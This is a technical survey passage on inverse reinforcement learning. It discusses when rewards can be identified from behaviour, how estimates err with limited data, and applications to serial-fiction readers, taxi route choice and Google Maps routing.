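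An analyst who isn't confident about the level of any reward may still know how two rewards are related. Only $d$ is unknown here, so one equation relating two rewards is enough to determine it. For example, if the commuter finds the journey equally unpleasant in both directions, $d$ must be 1.09, and the forecast for the closure is 60%.

### Readers who can leave a story

Anchors are easier to defend when the person can leave permanently. Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), in *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, studied 15 months of reading and payment records from a platform that publishes fiction in instalments. At each episode, a reader can pay to continue, wait for free access, or leave. Lee, Sudhir and Wang assume that leaving has zero reward and leads to a state with zero value, where nothing further happens.

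With an exit like this, the rewards are easy to calculate because the value of reaching an episode is $-\log\pi(\text{leave}\mid s)$. Suppose a reader with a discount factor of 0.9 gives up before the first episode 20% of the time and before the second 5% of the time. Reaching the first episode is worth 1.61 and reaching the second is worth 3.00, so reading the first has a reward of log 0.8 + 1.61 − 0.9 × 3.00 = −1.31. The negative reward means that the reader dislikes reading the first episode but does so to get to the second.

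If leaving before the second episode were really worth 1, perhaps because it is bedtime by then, the reward for the first episode would be −2.21, an error of 0.9. This is much smaller than the tenfold errors in the commuter's table because a reader leaves only once.

Lee and colleagues found two main groups of readers, one that pays to read and one that waits instead, which together account for most of the reading and nearly all the purchases. They used the inferred rewards to simulate other pricing rules. Rawat and Rust report that in these simulations, free access helped keen payers get through weaker episodes and could increase what they bought later, while putting paywalls on the most engaging episodes raised revenue. These forecasts depend on the assumption that leaving is equally attractive at every point in the story. If readers tend to reach certain episodes when they have something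 better to do, the inferred rewards for those episodes will be too low.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Machine learning researchers more often assume that the person cares which state she is in but not what she does there. Any preference between actions must then come from where they lead. Cao and colleagues show that a reward of this kind fits the behaviour if and only if some $v$ satisfies

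$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a_0\mid s)}=\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[p(s'\mid s,a)-p(s'\mid s,a_0)\big]\,v(s')$$

for every state and action, where $a_0$ is any fixed action used for comparison.

Unlike an anchor, this assumption can conflict with the data. The commuter's choices at home require $0.9\,d=\log4$, so $d=1.54$, but her choices at work require $0.9\,d=\log9$, so $d=2.44$. So if she is soft-optimal, she must care about at least one action for its own sake.

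Cao and colleagues suggest using the least-squares solution when no exact one exists. For the commuter, this gives $d=1.99$ and a forecast of 40% for the closure. The resulting reward still fits her routine exactly and, by the least-squares measure, depends on her actions as little as possible. But she may hate trains, and her routine gives no reason to assume that her dislike is as small as possible.

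Even when one state-only reward fits, others may fit too. The reward is identified up to a constant if every non-constant $v$ has an expected next value that depends on the action in at least one state. There is a simpler test when outcomes are certain and each state offers a choice of actions. Two states are *linked* if the person could reach either of them in one step from the same state. Home and work are linked, for example, because from home she can be in either place tomorrow. The reward is identifiable if chains of links connect all the states.

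Adding a clock breaks the links between morning and afternoon states if every morning state leads to an afternoon state and every afternoon state to a morning state. With a discount factor of 0.9 for each half-day, adding 0.9 to the reward of every morning state and subtracting 1 from that of every afternoon state would then leave her choices the same. This ambiguity is harmless until she is offered a job that lets her trade mornings for afternoons.

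### Adversarial IRL and the disabled ant

Fu, Luo and Levine (2018), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to learn state-only rewards with neural networks, without a model of the environment. In *adversarial IRL*, a network called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's moves from an imitator's, while the imitator learns to make moves that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. The discriminator gives a move from $s$ to $s'$ the score

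$$f(s,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s),$$

where $g$ is meant to be the reward and $h$ a potential. It then estimates the probability that the expert made the move as $e^{f}/(e^{f}+\pi(a\mid s))$, where $\pi$ is the imitator's policy.

If training succeeds completely, the imitator behaves exactly like the expert and the discriminator can do no better than 50% accuracy. This requires $f=\log\pi(a\mid s)$, and Kang points out that an analyst could have found this function by counting the expert's choices. Adversarial IRL adds the split of $f$ into $g$ and $h$.

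For a state-only reward $r$ and certain outcomes, we know that $\log\pi(a\mid s)=r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$. Write $\Delta=h-V$ for the error in the potential. Subtracting one expression for $\log\pi$ from the other gives

$$g(s)-r(s)-\Delta(s)+\gamma\Delta(s')=0$$

for every possible move. Only the last term depends on $s'$, so any two states that can follow $s$ have the same $\Delta$. If all the states are linked, $\Delta$ is the same everywhere, and $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant.

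The proof fails if any of its conditions is dropped. If $g$ can depend on the action, the full ambiguity from potential shaping returns. If outcomes are random, $h(s')$ varies with the outcome but $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ doesn't, so the two sides generally can't match. If the states fall into groups with no links between them, each group gets its own constant. If training stops early, the score partly reflects how far the training of the two networks has progressed. Cao and colleagues found that Fu and colleagues' original condition did not state clearly enough what role the actions play. For example, in an environment with one action and every transition possible, all the states are linked, but the person never makes a choice, so the analyst learns nothing about the reward.

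The best-known test used a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. Fu and colleagues inferred a reward from demonstrations of a healthy ant running forwards, then disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on that reward, and the ant learned to crawl. Rawat and Rust contrast this with the complete failure of the ant trained by generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which copies the expert without separating out a reward that can be reused. In a second test, Fu and colleagues changed the layout of a maze. Only adversarial IRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Rewards that could depend on actions encouraged the old route, which was now blocked.

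Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (*f-IRL*, 2020) repeated the ant test with a different method, and their ant also learned to crawl, using its disabled legs as supports. When they ran adversarial IRL themselves, they could not match its published performance, so they used the published score in their comparison.

The ant is a favourable case because its forward speed is part of its state, so a state-only reward is close to the true reward, and because the demonstrator in the repeat was a trained program with no habits or dislikes. Rawat and Rust say that economic applications rarely meet these conditions, because people's rewards usually depend on their actions. Lee and colleagues used adversarial IRL to infer their readers' rewards but let the reward depend on the action, so they needed the exit as an anchor.

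### Watching the same person in a second environment

An analyst who distrusts all these assumptions can wait for the road to close and observe how often the commuter still tries to set out. Any frequency determines her reward up to a constant. If she tries on 80% of mornings, $d$ is 0, and she values the two places equally. If she tries on about 4%, $d$ is 5.

Theorem 2 of Cao and colleagues says when this works in general. Suppose the analyst knows a soft-optimal person's policies in two environments, with the same reward in both. Some changes to the reward are invisible in the first environment because they are potential shaping there, and other changes are invisible in the second. Only a change that is invisible in both can escape the analyst, which means it must satisfy

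$$v_1(s)-\gamma_1\sum_{s'}p_1(s'\mid s,a)\,v_1(s')=v_2(s)-\gamma_2\sum_{s'}p_2(s'\mid s,a)\,v_2(s')$$

for every state and action. If every solution has a constant $v_1$ or $v_2$, the pair of environments is *value-distinguishing*. There is then either one reward, up to a constant, that explains both policies, or none at all.

Rolland and colleagues, in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to check this condition by computing the rank of a matrix. With $n$ states, the equations have $2n$ unknowns, and their coefficient matrix must have rank $2n-1$. For the open and closed roads, the equations for staying put make $v_1$ and $v_2$ equal in each place. The equation for setting out then becomes $v(\text{home})-0.9\,v(\text{work})=0.1\,v(\text{home})$, so home and work must have the same value. The rank is therefore 3, as required.

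This remedy assumes that the closure changes where her actions lead but not how she feels about them. Suppose she values the two places equally, but being turned back at the roadblock lowers her reward by an extra 4.5. She will then try to set out on about 4% of mornings, and the analyst will wrongly conclude that $d$ is 5.

### Watching someone with a different discount factor

The discount factor can also change while the environment stays the same. If the commuter's discount factor fell from 0.9 to 0.5, she would still set out on 80% of mornings under the reward with $d=0$, but on 31% under the reward with $d=5$.

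Rolland and colleagues prove that two known discount factors are enough to identify the reward under exactly the same condition that identifies a state-only reward. With the same transitions on both sides, the equation above requires the expected next value of $\gamma_1v_1-\gamma_2v_2$ to be the same for every action. If only constants have that property, $v_1$ and $v_2$ must be constant. Identification therefore also fails here in an environment with a clock. The result is still stronger than the state-only one, because the reward can depend on actions.

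Discount factors are hard to observe, but an experimenter can lower a person's effective discount factor by making the task end at random. If the task ends each day with probability 4/9, a person with a discount factor of 0.9 should plan as if her discount factor were 0.5. This works only if she believes the stated probability and if the task ending is worth the same to her whatever state she is in when it ends.

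### Why similar environments give unstable answers

As with the deadline, passing the rank test doesn't guarantee a usable estimate. Suppose the road stays open but one in a hundred attempts to reach work now fails. Under the reward with $d=0$, the commuter's routine doesn't change. With $d=5$, she sets out on 79.8% of mornings instead of 80%, and stays at work on 90.3% of days instead of 90%.

The analyst must infer the whole difference in value from a shift of 0.3 percentage points. Even if the analyst knew the old percentages exactly, they would need about 35,000 recorded days at work, or nearly a century, for that shift to be twice its standard error. With a shorter record, random variation could easily make the estimate of $d$ 10 or −5.

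Cao and colleagues suggest checking for this by comparing the largest singular value of the coefficient matrix with the second smallest, since the smallest is always zero because of the constant. The larger the ratio, the worse conditioned the equations are. The rank test can also pass when it should fail if the transition probabilities are estimated, because random errors will make two identical environments look slightly different. Rolland and colleagues therefore derive a separate condition for estimated probabilities.

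The best second environment separates consequences that used to go together, as the closure does. But changes this drastic are also the most likely to change how the person feels about her actions.

### More experts, and what they can't reveal

The rank test extends to any number of people who share a reward but face different circumstances. Each new person adds one unknown per state and one equation for each action in each state, so observing a third person can identify the reward when observing two does not.

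Some parts of a reward remain hidden however many people the analyst watches. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an *exogenous* variable, one that depends only on its own past and not on anyone's actions, such as the weather. The commuter gets the same weather whatever she does, so whether she loves or hates sunshine never affects her choices. The same is true of commuters in rainier towns, so watching them wouldn't reveal their feelings about sunshine either.

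This usually doesn't matter, because the preference won't affect her choices in a new environment either, as long as she still can't influence the weather. It would matter if she could choose which town to live in. Rolland and colleagues therefore also study when data from several experts are enough to find a good policy in a new environment, even if they don't identify the reward.

Analysts often don't know the discount factors of the people they watch. Rawat and Rust report that *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao and colleagues, 2024) showed that an analyst can identify both the rewards and the discount factors by observing experts with different planning horizons. This can't hold in every environment. Two commuters provide four percentages, but the analyst would have to find five unknowns (three differences between rewards and two discount factors). The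 same count rules out identification in every problem with two experts and two actions per state. A third expert or a third action removes this obstacle but doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

### Choosing the tasks

An analyst who can set the tasks doesn't need to wait for a useful change. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) split the reward in each task into a known part specific to that task and an unknown part that the person brings to every task. If the task is parallel parking, for example, the unknown part might include the driver's courtesy to other road users. They assume that the person plans perfectly and that the unknown part depends only on the state.

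The method is a binary search. In every state except one reference state, the person can either stay forever or move to the reference state, which has a reward of zero. The analyst adds a known bonus or penalty to each state's reward and observes whether the person stays.

Suppose being at work is worth 0.3 to the commuter, on a scale from −1 to 1, and home is the reference state. With no charge she stays at work, so being there is worth at least 0. With a charge of 0.5 a day she leaves, so it is worth at most 0.5. With a charge of 0.25 she stays, so it is worth between 0.25 and 0.5. Each demonstration halves the interval, and seven are enough to estimate the value to within 0.01. The same demonstrations can narrow the intervals for every state at once, so the number needed grows only as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, however many states there are.

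Earlier, a perfect planner's routine gave the analyst only inequalities, but here the analyst chooses where each new inequality falls, and the known payments set the reward's scale. Cao and colleagues note that related work that varied only the environment recovered the reward up to an unknown scale and a constant.

Nobody can rearrange a person's whole world in this way, so Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that arrive in any order, even one designed to cause trouble. A program proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only when the proposal falls short by more than $\varepsilon$. The program keeps an ellipsoid of candidate rewards and acts on the one at its centre. Each correction rules out half the ellipsoid, and the program draws the smallest new ellipsoid around what remains. With $m$ unknown numbers in the reward, it makes at most

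$$2m(m+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt{m}}{\varepsilon}$$

mistakes, however many tasks it meets. For 100 states and a tolerance of 0.01, this is about 164,000 corrections. It is a worst-case figure, but Amin and colleagues prove that, when someone else chooses the tasks, any method can be forced to make a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to $m\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

The guarantee covers the program's mistakes but does not ensure that it identifies the reward. If the same task came up every day, the program could copy the first demonstration forever without learning anything more about the reward, which would make it useful for that task but would not prepare it for any other.

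People usually demonstrate single trajectories rather than whole policies, which makes the starting state matter again. A person who starts each demonstration at the beginning of the task might never reach the state where the program went wrong. Amin and colleagues therefore have her start from that state, and they update the ellipsoid only after a batch of mistakes, to average out randomness. The bound on mistakes then grows by a factor of roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$.

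### Whether there is one reward to find

Every remedy that uses new observations assumes that the reward stays the same across them. Suppose the open-road data come from one commuter and the closed-road data from her neighbour, who tries to set out on 4% of mornings. An analyst who treats them as one person infers that $d$ is 5. But the neighbour may simply dislike travelling, and the estimate may be wrong for both.

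Extra data can sometimes expose the mistake. If $d$ were 5 for both, the neighbour would almost never leave work while the road was closed, because there would be no way back. The model predicts fewer than one departure in a million days. If the neighbour leaves on one day in ten, no shared reward fits. Theorem 2 allows for this case, in which no consistent reward exists. An analyst who has seen the neighbour only at home can't detect the mistake, because every percentage there corresponds to some $d$.

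Pooling many people's records can hide the differences between them. If half the commuters in a town have $d=0$ and half have $d=5$, they all behave alike while the road is open. When it closes, they try to set out on 42% of mornings on average, so the analyst infers a $d$ of 1.9, which no commuter has. *Content consumption with latent viewer types*, a page in the documentation of the econirl software package, describes a similar failure with simulated viewers. Some binge on one category and others soon tire of it, and a method that fits a single reward captures only one of the two types.

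Lee and colleagues deal with this by inferring the groups of readers together with their rewards. econirl includes a version of their method that finds the groups from pooled records without group labels. This version still assumes that everyone in a group has the same reward and that each person's reward doesn't change.

The second assumption may be wrong even for one person on one evening. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models people with inconsistent preferences, who spend long sessions on a media platform but get very little value from them. In this model, changes to the platform can steadily raise engagement until users abruptly quit. An analyst who set the reward for leaving to zero would interpret each long session as evidence that the person valued it, and would grow more confident with more sessions. The analyst has to decide whether to infer the reward the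 person acts on while watching or the one she holds later, when she wishes she had stopped.

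## Fitting a reward to a limited number of trajectories

Even when unlimited data would determine a reward, a short record can give a badly wrong estimate of it. Suppose the road to work closes and the analyst watches the commuter at home for five days. The commuter tries to set out on four of them. As before, the log-odds of trying with the road closed equal the difference between two immediate rewards, so unlimited data would determine that difference exactly.

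The estimated log-odds are $\log(4/1)=1.39$. When someone tries on $k$ days out of $n$, the standard error of the log-odds is about $\sqrt{1/k+1/(n-k)}$. Here that gives a rough 95% interval from −0.80 to 3.58, so she could normally try on anywhere from 31% to 97% of days. The table compares this record with a longer one and with one in which she tried on all five days. The last column converts the log-odds into $d$, how much better off she is at work than at home, for an analyst who already knows that she sets out on 80% of mornings when the road is open.

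| Days on which she tried | Estimated log-odds | Rough 95% interval | Implied $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 1.39 | −0.80 to 3.58 | 0, give or take 2.4 |
| 400 of 500 | 1.39 | 1.17 to 1.61 | 0, give or take 0.2 |
| 5 of 5 | Infinite | None | Minus infinity |

A commuter who tries to get home 80% of the time has about a one in three chance of trying on all five observed days. An analyst who inferred from those five days that she always tries would conclude that being at work is infinitely worse for her than being at home.

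### Small errors that grow

The frequency of a mistake measures its cost, so the actions a person rarely takes matter as much to the inference as the common ones, and the analyst has seen them least. Shehab and colleagues give a bound that shows how many visits this takes. If the analyst has seen $n$ independent choices in a state, and an action's true probability is at least $\alpha$, then with 95% confidence the logarithm of its observed frequency is within

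$$\frac{\epsilon}{\alpha-\epsilon},\qquad \epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\log 40}{2n}}$$

of the true value. The bound is useless until $\epsilon$ falls below $\alpha$. For an action that the person takes on one visit in five, this requires 47 visits. For an action that she takes on one visit in a hundred, it requires 18,445. This is a worst-case bound and typical errors are smaller, but they follow the same pattern.

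Errors can also grow when the analyst converts frequencies into rewards. In the commuter's ordinary routine, the anchors set the reward for staying at home to 0 and the reward for staying at work to 1.5. If both anchors are exactly right, the forecast for a closure is 81% with unlimited data. With 500 recorded days in each place, the rough 95% interval for the forecast runs from 40% to 96%. The analyst knows how often the commuter stays at home to within a few percentage points, but at a discount factor of 0.9 the calculation multiplies any error in the logarithm of that frequency by ten.

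### A reward that always fits

As we saw, the logarithm of a policy is a reward that reproduces it. With limited data, an analyst who uses the logarithms of the observed frequencies as rewards also reproduces any chance variation in the data. If the commuter tries on four days out of five, the reward is −0.22 for trying and −1.61 for staying. If the same habit happens to produce three attempts in five days, the rewards become −0.51 and −0.92, and the fit is again perfect.

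Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the problem is more general. For any family of policies, using their logarithms as the candidate rewards in maximum entropy IRL gives the same result as fitting the policies directly to the recorded choices, however small the dataset. The inferred reward therefore adds no information beyond what the fitted policy already contains.

Testing a reward on *held-out data*, meaning trajectories that the analyst kept back from the fitting, can reveal overfitting to accidents, but it can't show which of the rewards behind a policy is the true one. A reward that fits five attempts in five days gives zero probability to a day at home without an attempt, so the first such day shows that the reward is wrong. But every reward in a feasible set gives the same probability to every trajectory in the original environment, so the analyst needs a changed environment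 to distinguish them.

### Rules for choosing a reward

Every method of fitting a reward has a rule for choosing between candidate rewards. Some rules only choose between rewards that fit the behaviour equally well. Others allow a worse fit in exchange for a more plausible reward, and this trade-off is what protects against overfitting.

| Rule | What it assumes | Does it only choose among equally good fits? |
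|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | The person's behaviour beats the alternatives clearly | Yes, if some reward makes the behaviour optimal |
| Maximum entropy | The person is as random as the recorded averages allow | No. It chooses a policy and leaves the ambiguity about the reward |
| Bayesian prior | Some rewards are more plausible than others in advance | Only with unlimited data |
| Sparsity or low rank | The reward changes rarely or depends on few features | Yes, if the policy is known |
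| Average of the feasible set | Every policy is equally likely in advance | Yes |

Ng and Russell's margin method adds up, over all states, how much better the observed action is than the next best one. Doubling every reward doubles this total, so they also limit the size of the rewards and subtract a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of their absolute values. (This $\lambda$ is a penalty weight and has nothing to do with the noise in the person's choices.) On the closed road, with rewards between −1 and 1 and a commuter who always tries, the rule maximises

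$$r(\text{try})-r(\text{stay})-\lambda\big(|r(\text{try})|+|r(\text{stay})|\big).$$

If $\lambda$ is below 1, the inferred rewards are 1 for trying and −1 for staying. If $\lambda$ is above 1, both are zero. The formula doesn't depend on the length of the record, so five days and 500 days give the same rewards.

The penalty can be interpreted as a Bayesian prior. A *Laplacian prior* is a bell-like distribution with a sharp peak at zero, and its logarithm decreases linearly with the absolute value of the reward. Subtracting the penalty is therefore the same as adding the logarithm of a Laplacian prior. If we treat the exponential of the margin as a likelihood, the maximum margin reward is the most probable reward under that prior. This correspondence is only formal, because the exponential of the margin isn't the probability of any data.

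The amount of data does matter when the soft-optimal likelihood replaces the margin. The next table shows the most probable log-odds of trying on the closed road under three priors on the difference between the two rewards. The Gaussian prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the Laplacian prior has scale 1.

| Record | No prior | Gaussian prior | Laplacian prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0 |
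| 4 of 5 | 1.39 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| 5 of 5 | Infinite | 1.18 | 1.39 |
| 400 of 500 | 1.39 | 1.37 | 1.37 |

Both priors make the infinite estimate finite and have little effect after 500 days. The Laplacian prior also sets the estimate to exactly zero when the evidence is weak. It shrinks the estimate until the fitted model predicts one attempt fewer than she made, or until the estimate reaches zero, whichever comes first.

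In its original form, maximum entropy picks the most random policy whose average features match the recorded ones. After five attempts in five days, the only matching policy is to try every day. If the analyst lets the expected number of attempts differ from the recorded number by up to one, the most random policy tries on 80% of days, which is a log-odds of 1.39. This matches the Laplacian column, as do the results for the other rows, because allowing a tolerance on the averages is equivalent to putting a Laplacian prior on the weights. Neither method helps with potential shaping. If two rewards produce the chosen policy, maximum entropy gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

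### Priors that look neutral

An analyst who knows nothing about a person might give every reward between −1 and 1 the same prior probability. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prove that this popular choice can favour some policies over others. For example, suppose that the commuter's four rewards are drawn independently from this prior, the road is open, the discount factor is 0.9, and she plans perfectly. The probability is then 34% that she goes to work and stays there, 34% that she goes home and stays there, 29% that she travels back and forth every day, and only 3% that she always stays wherever she starts. That last policy is optimal only if staying at home and staying at work have nearly equal rewards, because otherwise a single journey would give her a higher reward every day afterwards.

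Lazzati and Metelli replace this prior with one that gives every policy the same weight. They put a uniform distribution on all rewards whose values and advantages stay within fixed bounds. An action's advantage is its long-run value minus the value of the state. They then average the rewards in the feasible set and call the result the *reward centroid*.

The average reward is useful because, for a fixed policy, total expected reward is linear in the reward function. Minimising the average loss over all the feasible rewards is therefore the same as planning once with the average reward. For a soft-optimal person with $\lambda=1$, this average is also easy to find. In the formula for the feasible set, each reward is $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ plus terms in the freely chosen $v$. The prior treats $v$ and $-v$ alike, so those terms average to zero and the average reward is $\log\pi(a\mid s)$. For a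 perfect planner, the average is the trivial reward that gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to anything else in the states she visits.

The centroid is therefore a conservative rule for acting under ignorance. On the closed road, following it means trying to set out every day, because that was the commuter's usual action at home. In one simulation, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the arrow controls of a grid, so that the action for moving left now moved right. The policy from the centroid largely repeated the expert's old actions.

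Lazzati and Metelli's prior also depends on the environment and on the behavioural model. A commuter's tastes don't depend on whether the road is open, so the prior can't be a belief about her tastes. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge this and describe the prior as a mathematical tool. They also note that the equal weighting of policies may not carry over to a new environment.

Estimating the centroid takes much less data for a perfect planner than for a noisy one. Suppose every trajectory visits both home and work. For a perfect planner, who does the same thing each time, the guarantee at 95% confidence requires four trajectories. For the soft-optimal commuter, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 in every reward requires about 532,000. This figure is very cautious, since by the usual normal approximation, about 3,500 visits to work would be enough to estimate the log probability of her rarest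 action, leaving work, to within 0.1.

### Looking for the simplest reward

Shehab and colleagues look for the reward with the fewest changes over time. When they know the policy, they choose among the rewards that fit it perfectly. With only recorded trajectories, they accept any policy within the error bound given above and look for the reward with the fewest changes that fits at least one of those policies.

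They tested this on a grid of 25 cells over 50 steps, with five changes of reward at random times. The algorithm found 1.1 changes on average from 200,000 trajectories, 3.5 from a million, and all five from eight million. If the visits were spread evenly, 200,000 trajectories would give 8,000 visits to each cell at each step. At the 99.99% confidence they asked for, the bound on the error in the log-frequency of an action chosen one time in five would be about 0.14. Some of the changes added at most 0.1 to any reward, so the algorithm could treat them as noise. Too little data made the reward look simpler than it was and never more complicated, so the errors are at least in a predictable direction.

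The low-rank version assumes that the reward at every step is a mixture of a few unknown features. Shehab and colleagues write the rewards as a table with one column per step and look for the smallest number of features that can be combined to produce every column. That search is very hard in general, so they minimise the sum of the table's singular values, a standard substitute. In a test with two true features, one for a home cell and one for a water cell, the method recovered both. But many pairs of features can produce the same table, so they had to align the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them.

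### How quickly the errors shrink

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2026 that the squared error in a reward's weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of trajectories. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as much data. The result requires

- a known environment with a known finite horizon;
- independent, complete trajectories, and enough of them to pass a threshold set by the environment;
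- a reward that is a weighted sum of known, bounded features;
- data that would identify every weight if they were unlimited.

It doesn't require the person to visit every state. A proof also shows that no method can improve on this rate when outcomes are certain and the model is correct.

Inverting the matrix from the identifiability test gives the standard errors of the fitted weights. Suppose the commuter is observed over $n$ undiscounted two-day records, and the reward has one weight for days at work and another for journeys. When the true weights are near zero, the standard errors are about $\sqrt{8/n}$ for the work weight and $\sqrt{4/n}$ for the journey weight. These are 0.28 and 0.20 with 100 records, and 0.028 and 0.020 with 10,000. If the matrix is nearly singular, as in the strike where one journey in a hundred succeeds, the squared errors still shrink as $1/n$ but are much larger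 for any given $n$.

The guarantee also holds when the person isn't soft-optimal, but the weights then converge to those whose soft-optimal policy is closest to her behaviour. These may differ from her true weights, in which case more data make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

Random outcomes can also cause overfitting. Suppose trains fail one morning in ten, but none fails during the weeks on record. The commuter spends more days at work than the model predicts, and a method that matches averages will attribute the extra days to a taste for work rather than to luck. Maximum likelihood avoids this by fitting only the choices she made in each state she reached. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the two methods agree with unlimited data, and with any amount of data when outcomes are not random. But when outcomes are random, the likelihood can have several local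 maxima, and an algorithm may stop at one that isn't the highest. Matching averages avoids this, because any local optimum is also a global one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether an efficient algorithm can avoid both mistaking luck for preference and stopping at the wrong maximum.

### Confidence intervals with flexible models

When there are many states, the analyst can't count the choices made in each one and has to use a flexible model such as a neural network. These models smooth their estimates to avoid overfitting. The smoothing biases the estimates, and therefore any forecast or reward calculated from them. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for this bias and can be far too narrow.

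Van der Laan and colleagues first estimate the policy and the transition probabilities and use them to calculate the quantity of interest, such as how much better one policy is than another. They then correct for errors in these estimates by adding a term based on how the recorded choices and outcomes differ from the fitted ones, weighted by how much each difference affects the answer. The remaining error depends on squares and products of the original errors, so two errors of 10% leave one of roughly 1%. If the remaining error shrinks faster than ordinary sampling error, the usual 95% interval becomes valid as the number of trajectories grows.

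Their theory assumes that the person is soft-optimal with a known discount factor, that her environment and policy don't change over time, and that she takes every action with a probability above some positive minimum. The trajectories also have to be independent, and the analyst has to fit the models on different trajectories from those used for the correction. The analyst doesn't need to know the transition probabilities.

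An interval for the reward itself requires an anchor, but an interval for the difference between two policies in the original environment does not. The reward interval doesn't account for uncertainty about whether the anchor is right.

### When the analyst has only recordings

Many analysts can't experiment in the environment or ask the person to continue from a new state. They have to estimate the transitions from the same records they use to infer the reward, so an error in the estimated transitions can cause an error in the inferred reward. Suppose trains fail one morning in ten. Ten recorded journeys will include no failure about 35% of the time, and the analyst may conclude that trains always run. If being at work is worth 5 more than being at home and the discount factor is 0.9, the analyst then overestimates the value of setting out by 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.45. To explain why the person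 doesn't set out more often, the analyst has to infer a reward for setting out that is 0.45 too low.

The records contain no evidence about the reward for actions that nobody took, so the estimate depends on the method. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm for soft-optimal behaviour replaces a frequency of zero with a small minimum chosen by the analyst, which limits how low an untried action's estimated reward can be. A neural network instead extends the pattern it has learned from other actions, and it often overestimates the reward for unfamiliar ones. A planner that maximises the estimated reward will then favour those overestimated actions.

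*SR-Reward* (Azad, Padar and colleagues, 2025) rewards states and actions according to how often the demonstrator goes on to visit their features. To penalize departures from the demonstrations, it also adds small random disturbances to the recorded states and actions during training, and teaches the network to give these altered copies less reward the further they are from the originals. In a test with a simulated robot hand, the network without the penalty gave similar total rewards to expert trajectories and to badly corrupted copies. With the penalty, the reward fell steeply as the corruption increased.

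The penalty works only near the demonstrations, because the disturbances are small. Azad and colleagues warn that an agent free to explore could still find distant states with inflated rewards, so they recommend the method for learning from fixed records. The method also makes the strong assumption that people value the states they pass through, so it would assign a high reward to a dismal station where a commuter changes trains every day.

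Analysts often judge a network by how closely its values satisfy the Bellman equation, but values that nearly satisfy it can still be far from correct. Rawat and Rust point out that adding a constant $C$ to a correct value function leaves an error of only $(1-\gamma)C$ in the equation. With the monthly discount factor of 0.9999 that Rust used for buses, values that are off by 100 in every state leave an error of 0.01. An error shared by every state is harmless, since it doesn't affect any choice. But if the records rarely connect two groups of states, the fitted values can rank the groups wrongly by a large margin even when the error in the equation is just as small.

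### Networks with more parameters than they need

A network with enough parameters can represent almost any reward, including one that fits every chance detail of the recorded behaviour. It may also be hard to train, because its likelihood can have many local peaks. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) addresses the training problem. Its reward network has one hidden layer, starts with random weights, and can only produce rewards up to a fixed size. The algorithm trains only the hidden layer. If that layer is wide enough, the algorithm finds a reward within $\varepsilon$ of the global optimum in a number of steps that grows as $\varepsilon^{-8}$, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number of steps by 256.

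The algorithm increases the likelihood of the recorded demonstrations, so its guarantee covers how well it optimises, not how many demonstrations the analyst needs. When the record is short, the global optimum can overfit. If a person makes an attempt on each of five recorded days, the reward with the highest likelihood is the one that makes trying look as good as the limit on the reward's size allows.

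### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Route choice is the best-developed test of these ideas on human trajectories. The modern work began with *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), in which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues proposed a model that assigns probabilities to whole sequences of decisions. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), the same team trained a model on more than 100,000 miles of driving by over 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They used it to predict a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination of a partly completed journey.

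The reward of a road segment depended on features such as the type of road and the number of lanes. Thousands of segments share a few weights, so one driver's odd detour barely changes them, which limits overfitting. The model can also make predictions for streets that no taxi in the data had used. However, it gives two streets with the same features the same reward, even if drivers know to avoid one of them.

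### 360 million parameters for Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) tests what happens when each street gets its own parameter. The road network has about 200 million states. The engineers took trips from a two-week period, removed those with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual length, and split the rest by date into 110 million for training and 10 million for validation. They compared a linear reward with 3,900 parameters, a neural network with 144,000, and a *sparse* model with one parameter for each of the network's 360 million connections. The neural network and sparse model could also be added together.

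A car journey in the data covers about 100 road segments, so the training set contains roughly 30 traversals for each sparse parameter. Many parameters have far fewer because traffic concentrates on main roads. The engineers started these parameters at zero and penalised their absolute values with a weight of $10^{-7}$, which acts as a Laplacian prior, so a street can keep its default reward when there is little evidence against it. They also started all the models from an existing hand-tuned reward, based on travel time with penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. They allowed no segment to have a positive reward.

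The table shows how often the top-ranked route exactly matched the driver's on held-out car journeys in nine cities. Receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP), the method the engineers introduced, assumes that drivers make soft-optimal choices for a limited number of steps and then follow a perfectly planned route.

| Reward model | Maximum margin | Bayesian | Maximum entropy | RHIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
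| Linear | 42.4% | 45.2% | 45.2% | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 42.4% | 46.2% | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| Sparse | 48.5% | 49.0% | 49.2% | 49.3% |
| Neural network and sparse | 46.8% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 50.3% |

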